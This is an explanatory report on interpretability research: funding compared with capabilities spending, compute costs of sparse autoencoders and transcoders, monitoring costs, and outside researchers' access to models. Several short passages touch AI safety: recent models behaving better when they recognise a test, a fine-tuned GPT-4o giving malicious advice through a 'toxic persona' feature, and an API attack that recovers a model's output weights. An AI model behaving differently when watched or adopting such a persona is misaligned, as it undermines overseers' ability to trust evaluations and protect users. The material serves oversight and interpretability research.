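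The talks led to a partnership. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own software to look for problems in models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

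In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Apollo Research, by contrast, will publish two reports under the same programme, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Outside critics think that even the assessors have too little freedom. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

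Buying Goodfire would have given OpenAI much more control over interpretability research than the partnership does. Goodfire employed 29 of the 122 people in McAleese's interpretability category, and about a third of the 82 who didn't work at Anthropic. OpenAI would have controlled what Goodfire's researchers could study and publish. Other developers would have had good reason to stop giving Goodfire access to their models, since a rival would own it. The researchers might have done better work with access to OpenAI's models and computers, but the partnership already gives them some of that access.

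The $5 billion purchase price would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders and added nothing to the research budget. The number of people working on interpretability would not have changed immediately. Some shareholders might have used the proceeds to fund new research, but they would not have had to.

### Grants and government programmes

Philanthropy matters more to universities and independent researchers than its size suggests, because they have few other ways to pay for this work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to give out about $40 million over five months. The call covered 21 research areas, several of them in interpretability. If a quarter of the money went to those, interpretability received about $10 million.

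Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million in 2025 to 27 projects on the science of AI safety, only some of which concern the internals of models. Eric Schmidt also supports interpretability as an investor in Goodfire.

Philanthropic funders together probably give interpretability $10 million to $40 million a year. The high figure allows for a larger share of Coefficient Giving's grants, other donors, and growth since 2025. Multi-year grants, like venture rounds, make annual spending hard to estimate because funders announce the full amount at the start and researchers spend it gradually.

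Government programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and later contributions raised this to about £27 million. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended, and interpretability is one of many subjects it covers. If interpretability receives a fifth of the money over two years, it will get about £2.7 million a year. Some of the £27 million came from Schmidt Sciences and AI companies, so adding the whole amount to their own giving would count those contributions twice.

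The US National Science Foundation instead paid for shared equipment. In 2024 it awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by David Bau's group at Northeastern University. The project runs large open-weight models and lets researchers elsewhere experiment on their internals over the internet. Spread over four years, the award would be a little over $2 million a year. It is probably worth more than that to the field, because university groups that can use the service don't have to buy the machines.

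Universities also support interpretability through ordinary salaries and doctoral stipends, which don't appear in grant announcements. Roughly 100 to 250 full-time equivalents at $100,000 to $200,000 each would cost $10 million to $50 million a year. That range includes most of the government money above and probably some of the philanthropy.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), this is the company's largest expense, and it covers the chips, data centres and power for training models as well as for running them for customers. Most of it turns out to be research:

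| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The first row and the total come from the accounts, and Tom's Hardware estimated the other two rows. Research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year and rose from about half of the total to two thirds. The increase, $4.7 billion over six months, is about twenty times what the field of interpretability probably spends in a year.

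Besides capabilities research, the last category includes Anthropic's safety and interpretability work and employees' use of Claude for tasks such as drafting contracts and answering email. It leaves out researchers' pay. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between research and customers, so outsiders can't check the split.

Doubling the half-year figure gives about $12 billion a year, a cautious estimate because spending is still rising fast. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts the company's computing bill for 2025 at $7.33 billion, so it spent about $5 billion in the second half of that year. If the bill reaches $13 billion in the second half of 2026 and two thirds is again for research, research computing for the year comes to about $15 billion. Adding $2 million for each of 1,900 capabilities researchers brings the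 total to about $19 billion.

The prospectus reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge rather than money spent. The charge was on notes that investors can exchange for shares, which become a bigger liability as the company becomes more valuable. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million. It has also signed agreements to buy up to about $800 billion of computing over the next decade, but it can cancel some of them, and much of the capacity will serve customers.

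### OpenAI and everyone else

OpenAI hasn't published accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statement and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In 2025, OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

The reported totals don't separate research from serving customers. Anthropic's accounts give a rough guide to the split: training, research and internal use made up about 36% of its operating costs in the first half of 2025 and 35% a year later. Applying 35% to OpenAI's costs gives about $12 billion for these uses in 2025. OpenAI's share could be lower because it has many more free users than Anthropic, but its total spending has probably grown a good deal since 2025.

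Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers don't report what they spend on frontier models. The high estimate for capabilities assumes that all developers together spend five times as much as Anthropic, the same multiple used in the middle estimate of their staff. This could be too high, because other developers may have less computing power per researcher than Anthropic. The low estimate includes only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is certainly too low.

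These figures exclude what Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in data centres and chips. Much of that capacity runs ordinary cloud services or serves AI products to customers. The companies recover the cost of the rest by renting it out, so counting both the investment and the rent would count the same research spending twice. Anthropic alone has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google.

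### Two hundred to one

These ranges are so wide that an ordinary average would be too close to the top. The geometric mean (the square root of the low figure times the high one) is a fairer midpoint. It gives about $220 million for interpretability and $48 billion for capabilities, a ratio of a little over 200 to 1. Comparing opposite ends of the two ranges gives ratios from about 35 to 1 to 1,300 to 1, but either extreme would require many errors in the same direction.

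The largest uncertainty is how much companies' interpretability teams spend on computing. If these teams used as much computing per person as capabilities researchers do, the high estimate for interpretability would rise from $700 million to more than $1.2 billion. A few decisions could also change the ratio. One percent of Anthropic's research computing costs about $120 million a year, and moving that much to interpretability would increase the whole field's funding by about half.

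| Yearly research spending, including computing | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: AI companies' own teams | $32 million | $520 million | 35 to 130 people at $0.9 million to $4 million each |
| Interpretability: start-ups | $20 million | $90 million | Goodfire's 2025 staff, or its 2026 round spent over two years, plus smaller firms |
| Interpretability: philanthropy | $10 million | $40 million | Assumed share of AI safety grants |
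| Interpretability: governments and universities | $10 million | $50 million | 100 to 250 people at $100,000 to $200,000 each |
| Interpretability: total | $72 million | $700 million | Sum of the rows above |
| Capabilities: Anthropic | $12 billion | $19 billion | First-half 2026 research computing doubled, or with further growth and pay |
| Capabilities: other developers | $12 billion | $76 billion | OpenAI alone in 2025, or four times Anthropic's high figure |
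| Capabilities: total | $24 billion | $95 billion | Sum of the two rows above |

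## How much computing power does interpretability use, and how much does it need?

The largest interpretability project with a published compute figure used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much. That is the highest published estimate for a single model, but Grok 4 dates from 2025, and training the newest models has probably taken more.

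The computing power interpretability needs depends on how much of a model researchers want to explain. Tracing one behaviour in a small model costs a few hundred dollars. Checking how all the features of a large model act together would take more computing power than any company has.

### From activations to tested features

Researchers working with SAEs and transcoders usually run the model to collect activations, train a dictionary of features for each layer, label the features, and test them by intervening on the model.

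Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model does about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Collecting activations therefore takes about as much compute as running the model on the same text for any other purpose.

Training the dictionaries usually costs far more. Suppose the activations at one layer consist of *d* numbers and researchers want *m* features. An SAE has one matrix that turns the *d* numbers into *m* features and another that turns the features back into *d* numbers, so it has about 2*dm* parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to calculate the output and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. For *T* tokens of text, this gives

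training FLOP ≈ 12 × *d* × *m* × *T*

The true figure is slightly lower, because the adjustments stop at the SAE and don't have to pass back into the model.

Doubling the number of features doubles the training compute, and larger dictionaries tend to be trained on more text as well. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a collection of more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens and those of about a million on 16 billion, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A million-feature dictionary is 64 times as wide and is trained on four times as much text, so by the formula it takes 256 times as much compute. On the smallest Gemma 2 model, where *d* is 2,304, the compute rises from 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>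 FLOP.

Features come without names. To label one, researchers usually give a language model the passages where the feature fires most strongly and ask what the passages have in common. They then test the feature by suppressing or strengthening it and rerunning the model under study, as in the Dallas experiment. One test takes no more compute than running the model on a prompt, but there can be a very large number of tests.

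### A worked example

A hypothetical model with 60 layers and *d* = 7,168 would have about 40 billion parameters if it used all of them on every token. Training an SAE with about a million features (*m* = 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576) on one layer, using 10 billion tokens, would take 12 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Training one for each of the 60 layers would take about 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

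We can estimate the cost of this compute by assuming that researchers rent Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour. An H100 can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that, or 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour.

| Step | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model once over the text | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 560 | $1,400 |
| Train 60 SAEs | 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 38,000 | $95,000 |
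| Label 63 million features | 1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7,100 | $18,000 |
| Test each feature once | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3,500 | $9,000 |
| Alternative to the SAEs: one cross-layer transcoder | 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 600,000 | $1.5 million |

The labelling row is based on a model of the same size reading 2,000 tokens per feature, and the testing row is based on 1,000. Both rows include only the cost of running the chips. Buying the labels from a commercial model at one cent each would cost about $630,000, more than six times the cost of training the SAEs.

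Storage can also cost more than training. Each activation takes 2 bytes, so all of them would fill 10<sup>10</sup> × 60 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 8.6 petabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $170,000 a month.

Researchers can avoid storing activations by training all 60 SAEs while the model runs, but then they have to keep the model and 900 billion SAE parameters in memory together. Or they can train one SAE at a time and run the model again for each layer. The repeated runs could add as much as 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and nearly double the total compute, though stopping each run at the layer the SAE is trained on would save about half of the added compute.

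The 60 SAEs take about 1/9,000 of the computing that went into Grok 4, and the cross-layer transcoder takes about 1/600. But Grok 4 is probably much larger than the invented model, so a fairer comparison is with training the invented model itself. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The SAEs would add about 2% to that, and the cross-layer transcoder about 35%.

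A million features per layer may also be far too few. Amodei guessed that a small model has about a billion concepts. With a billion features at every layer, training the SAEs would take about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and training the cross-layer transcoder would take more computing than training Grok 4 did. Neither estimate includes the computing for any extra training text. In 2024 Anthropic said that finding the full set of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with its methods at the time would take far more computing than training the model had.

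Testing combinations of features would take even more compute. The 63 million features in the example form about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> pairs, and testing every pair on 1,000 tokens would take 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, more than 300 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody would test every pair, since most features rarely fire together. But Nanda's worry about harmless-looking neurons is about combinations, so researchers would need some way to choose which ones to test.

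### Paying for every later layer

An ordinary SAE handles a single layer, but each feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the output of its own layer and every later one. In the invented model, a feature in layer 1 needs 60 sets of output weights, and a feature in layer 60 needs one. Across all layers, that makes 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 output matrices. Adding the 60 input matrices gives 1,890, compared with 120 for the SAEs, so the transcoder needs about 16 times as much compute.

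Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers and 8 billion parameters (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*). The transcoder has 32,768 features per layer, which implies about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B-Base.

Most of the multiplications in such a transcoder are by zero, since only a few features fire on each token. Zhuo and colleagues allowed 360 active features per token out of nearly 1.2 million. If a computer could skip the inactive features when calculating the output, the compute needed for the cross-layer transcoder in the invented example would fall almost a hundredfold, to about 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The remaining compute would be used to find which features are active.

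In practice the savings are much smaller. On 128 GPUs, Zhuo and colleagues cut the time for a training step from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a factor of 2.9. Dividing the matrices between the GPUs more efficiently gave a factor of 1.9 without skipping any zeros. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a transcoder design that could in principle run part of its calculation up to 160 times as fast as a standard one. It ran only about twice as fast, because the chip spent its time fetching weights from memory.

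The step time also gives a check on the formula. If each timed step covered 8,192 tokens, the full run of 3.2 billion tokens took about 5,000 GPU-hours even with the faster method. The formula gives 1,300 GPU-hours for H100s running at 40% of peak speed. ByteDance may have used slower chips, but the example's $1.5 million estimate for the cross-layer transcoder could easily be several times too low.

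The 5,000 hours also cover only one finished transcoder. Zhuo and colleagues trained three competing designs for comparison, and more versions to see how size affected the results. One competing design, the JumpReLU method that Ameisen and colleagues used, controls the number of active features only indirectly, so researchers have to repeat the training with different settings until they get the number they want.

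The finished transcoder did not reproduce 27% of the variation in the outputs it was imitating. In tests with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, doubling the number of features lowered this error by about 11%. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. Zhuo and colleagues write that the cost of training kept them from trying larger sizes.

Using the model's own neurons, which need no dictionary, takes much less compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small correction to the output. In the invented model, that correction would have about 50 million parameters per layer, compared with 15 billion for an SAE. On the models they tested, the pruned version's text predictions were closer to the original model's than those of versions built from transcoders, but it reproduced the activations less exactly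 and missed some very specific concepts.

### What real projects have used

Shabalin and Piotrowski give unusually detailed compute figures for an interpretability paper. They worked mostly on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using Nvidia H200 chips. Training a transcoder on one layer took about 3 hours with most settings, and training five transcoders on all 34 layers took about 140 hours. Repeated runs with different settings used about 300 hours for one kind of transcoder and 225 to 350 for another.

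Shabalin and Piotrowski estimate that their whole paper took 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, or about $3,000 at $2.50 an hour. About two thirds of that time was spent training transcoders and the rest evaluating them. The evaluation also needed at least 73,000 calls to Claude models, which judged how easy the features were to interpret and to tell apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski think most of their estimates are too high, but the estimates exclude exploratory runs that produced no published numbers.

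Smaller projects cost less than a laptop. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. The vision-model experiments used two RTX 3090 gaming cards, and each SAE took about 12 hours.

When researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that are already trained, most of the compute goes to experiments. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used the ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs to study whether Gemma 2 2B plans its words in advance. The project took 250 GPU-hours on four A40s, which are slower than H100s. Tracing the features took 10 GPU-hours, and intervening on groups of them took 240.

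For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 10 billion tokens of text, making four passes through it on 32 H200s. The formula gives about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 5,800 GPU-hours, for about $14,500. They may not have needed all of this compute, since the training error had mostly levelled off after about 4,000 steps. An extra round of training on chat conversations brought no consistent improvement.

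Google DeepMind's releases are much larger. Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing used for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which is the source of the 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP figure at the start of this section. That much computing would cost about $110,000 at the same rental price. *Gemma Scope* reports about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, which would cost about $450,000 a month to store in the cloud. The training produced more than 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates.

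Google DeepMind followed it in December 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. The company said it had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, but those figures aren't enough to calculate the FLOP used.

The best-known SAEs on closed models are older. In 2024 Anthropic trained three on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but if *d* were about 12,000, training that SAE would have taken about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without any savings from skipping zeros. The SAE still lost so much information that when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's version of them, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the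 computing power.

### The cost of keeping watch

A dictionary only has to be trained once, but a company that wants to monitor its model would have to run the dictionary on every token. Zhao and colleagues mapped the active features and the connections between them for each step of Llama's written reasoning, then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the shape of the map. On arithmetic problems, the classifier scored 92 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while the best method that looks only at the model's output or raw activations scored 76. Their dataset had about 290,000 reasoning steps. They say the method takes orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives, and they intend it for research, not for checking answers in a product.

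Limited computing power favours simple monitoring tools, as the invented model shows. Processing one token takes about 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, takes about 14,000 more, a negligible amount. Finding the active features at one layer with a million-feature SAE adds about a fifth to the computation needed to run the model. Doing so at all 60 layers takes eleven times as much computation as the model itself. A company could run probes on every conversation, but would probably use full SAEs only on a small sample or on cases that something else had flagged.

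### Models that are simple by design

Developers could train a model to be easier to understand from the start, instead of only trying to interpret it afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models that write Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero.

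The circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For example, one model needed only 12 components with 9 connections between them to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. But Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability.

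Models with scattered non-zero weights run inefficiently mainly because of how chips are designed. GPUs are fast because they have special units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with these units, but only about 60 trillion without them. When the non-zero weights are scattered, the chip has to either multiply blocks made mostly of zeros or work without the special units. Other chips would have a similar problem, because they would need extra space for wiring that could carry any weight to any calculating unit.

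Training adds to the extra compute these models need. They start with all their weights and lose them gradually over the first half of training or longer, and calculating the weight updates still involves every weight. Finding the circuits afterwards also takes a lot of compute. For each combination of model and task, the researchers ran 256 searches with different settings to find the smallest circuit that could perform the task.

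Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the penalty a lot, but not enough for sparse models to match ordinary ones. They conclude that training interpretable frontier models this way, or fully interpreting existing ones, will be infeasible. A training run that used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as Grok 4's would cost roughly $90 billion to $900 billion at the rental price used above. The leading companies together spend something like $48 billion a year on capabilities. Each answer would also cost customers 100 to 1,000 times as much.

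The researchers suggest building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, in the hope that the same patterns turn up in frontier models. Even that might cost $55 million to $550 million if it took 100 to 1,000 times the computing power originally used for GPT-3, although developers can now reach that level of ability with much less computing power than OpenAI needed in 2020. A cheaper idea is to train a sparse model to match an existing one on a narrow subject such as deception. They have tried this kind of matching only on small models and simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark.

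### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI made the clearest public promise of computing power for safety research. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said that over four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company had ten times as much by 2026, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the total. The announcement was also unclear about whether the team could use a fifth of the machines throughout the four years or would get a fixed amount of computing time to use up gradually.

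By all accounts the team got much less. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. No public figures show how much compute it used. Interpretability was only part of the team's work, but team members contributed to the 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, which OpenAI published a few weeks after dissolving the team.

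No leading developer seems to have disclosed since then what share of its computing goes to safety or interpretability. Anthropic's accounts don't separate either one from the rest of its research computing. If each of its roughly 50 interpretability researchers uses $0.2 million to $2 million of computing a year, as assumed earlier, together they would use $10 million to $100 million, or 0.1% to 0.8% of the $12 billion total. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed spending per researcher, so it is a poor substitute for a published number.

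A small increase in interpretability's share of computing would fund a lot of work with current methods. One percent of Anthropic's research computing, $120 million, would pay for about 80 cross-layer transcoders of the size in the worked example. Twenty percent would be about $2.4 billion, more than ten times what interpretability probably receives from all sources worldwide.

### What a university can afford

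A university group can easily afford to study small models and can sometimes afford to train dictionaries for medium-sized ones. The table uses a single price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, which is too high for the older chips and possibly too low for the newer ones.

| Task | GPU-hours | Cost | Within a university's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one SAE on a language model | 24 | $60 | Yes |
| Study one behaviour with ready-made SAEs | 250 | $600 | Yes |
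| Compare neurons with transcoders, mostly on a 4-billion-parameter model | 1,000–1,200 | $2,500–$3,000 | Yes |
| Train a cross-layer transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter model | about 5,000 | $12,500 | With a grant |
| Train transcoders for all layers of Llama 3.1 8B | about 5,800 | $14,500 | With a grant |
| Train SAEs for all layers of the invented 60-layer model | 38,000 | $95,000 | Only with a large grant |
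| Train a cross-layer transcoder for the same model | 600,000 | $1.5 million or more | No |
| Train a weight-sparse model with GPT-3's abilities | 22–220 million | $55–$550 million | No |

The SAEs for the 60-layer model cost about as much as employing a university researcher for a year. A well-funded group could pay that once, but would find it harder to pay for the failed attempts that come before a good result, or to repeat the work when a better model comes out a few months later. The group would also need engineers who can run a large training job and enough memory to load the model.

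Sharing trained dictionaries saves researchers a lot of money. The planning study cost a few hundred dollars because Google DeepMind had already trained the SAEs and released them for free. A public body could also pay to train dictionaries and share them, but the prices at the bottom of the table would soon limit how many it could fund. The $9 million that the US National Science Foundation gave the National Deep Inference Fabric would cover six cross-layer transcoders for the 60-layer model, with nothing left for staff, storage or experiments.

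## What can researchers outside the AI companies study?

Anyone can study the internals of an open-weight model, although the largest ones need more memory than most university groups have. Outside researchers have almost no access to the internals of closed frontier models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside teams work inside the companies, but Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the only one known to cover a model's internals.

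The best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models that came out four to seven months earlier. Interpretability researchers outside the AI companies are probably more than a year behind, because they need time to build tools for each new model and usually study much smaller ones.

### What each level of access allows

Customers of a closed model see only text, in a chat window or through the model's programming interface (API). They can test the model and read whatever reasoning the company displays, but they can't do interpretability research. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, partly because such tests show how the system would really behave. This reason is weaker for recent models, which sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it.

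Some APIs also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model thought each next token was. Researchers can use them to measure how sure a model was of an answer without asking the same question hundreds of times. They can also work out one fact about its internals. In its last step, a language model turns a list of *d* activations, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

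scores = *W* *h*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*. Someone who obtains the full scores for more than *d* prompts will find that only *d* of the lists are independent, and so learns the model's width. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published this attack in 2024. For less than $20, they recovered all of *W* for two small OpenAI models, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack as one of the risks of giving outsiders more than a model's text output.

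Some companies sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. Outsiders can use it to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They could not see what had changed inside the model. OpenAI's researchers later used an SAE to examine GPT-4o's activations and found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the effect. Outsiders who wanted to study the internals had to reproduce the behaviour in small open-weight models.

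Interpretability proper starts with access to a model's activations. Researchers who can read activations can train probes and SAEs, and those who can also change them can run tests like the Dallas experiment. Charnock and colleagues class reading activations as "grey-box" access and changing them as "white-box" access, so if a company offered only grey-box access, researchers could train a probe but couldn't run the experiment that would test it.

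Anthropic has a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into written explanations. The AI news site The Decoder reports a test in which AI agents had to find out why a deliberately mistrained model misbehaved. They found the cause in 12% of runs with the NLA, and almost never with SAEs or by talking to the model. That success rate is low, but outside researchers could not try the method on a closed model at all.

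Researchers who have a model's full weights can take measurements without requesting each one. They can train transcoders, trace circuits and calculate gradients, which show how a small change at one point in the model would alter its output. Other people can also use the weights to repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model at any time.

Training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) help explain where a behaviour came from. In another case that The Decoder describes, Claude answered English prompts in the wrong language. The NLA's explanations indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data paired English prompts with foreign-language answers, and later found such examples. An outsider with access only to the activations could have made the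 same guess, but would have needed the training data to check it.

Most developers of open-weight models release neither their training data nor their checkpoints. Two exceptions are the research group EleutherAI, whose Pythia models come with 154 checkpoints each, and the Allen Institute for AI, with its OLMo models. The largest Pythia has 12 billion parameters and the largest OLMo 32 billion, so outside researchers can study how features form during training only in fairly small models.

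### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier closed models, and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead. The time between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in its study of January 2023 to October 2025.

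The "not clearly ahead" test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index from many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the stricter version works. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, less than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day every day until somebody released a better open-weight model.

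Epoch also measured the difference in scores, which averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too small for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best closed models to themselves, so the index can't include them.

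The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI reported that the best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, in February.

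AISI also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives the upper figure of seven months. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. Its internal testing in 2025 found lags of six to ten months.

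AISI warned against applying its result to other abilities or assuming that open-weight models would match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The warning looks sensible so far. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart but was still far behind the leading US models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

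The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60.

### Why interpretability researchers are further behind

The benchmark lag measures only the wait until outsiders can download a model of a given ability. Someone then has to train dictionaries for the model before outsiders can trace its features. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provides dictionaries for its own Gemma 3 models, nine months after the models themselves.

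Suppose a closed model came out in January 2026. A comparable open-weight model would arrive four to seven months later. If the dictionaries then took nine months and the research another three, the first findings would appear between May and August 2027, 16 to 19 months after the closed model. Probes and studies of single neurons don't need dictionaries, so they could start the day the weights came out and avoid most of the nine-month wait.

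Researchers also tend to choose small models. Four of the studies mentioned in earlier sections state clearly which model they used, and a fifth comes from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*:

| Work from 2026 | Model | Parameters | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata's neuron study | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | almost 7 years |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B (mostly) | 4 billion | at least 9 months |
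| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | at least 17 months |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 billion | at least 8 months |
| Ayonrinde and Lindsey | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | about 6 months |

The ages marked "at least" are counted only up to January 2026, so the true ages are probably higher. Five studies are too few to represent the field, but their median model size, 8 billion parameters, is less than a hundredth that of the largest open-weight models.

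Researchers use small models partly because they make it quicker to try an idea and compare the result with earlier papers. Dictionaries also already exist for these models, which attracts more research to them. A shortage of hardware doesn't fully explain the choice, since Zhao and colleagues worked at Meta and Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance, and neither company is short of GPUs.

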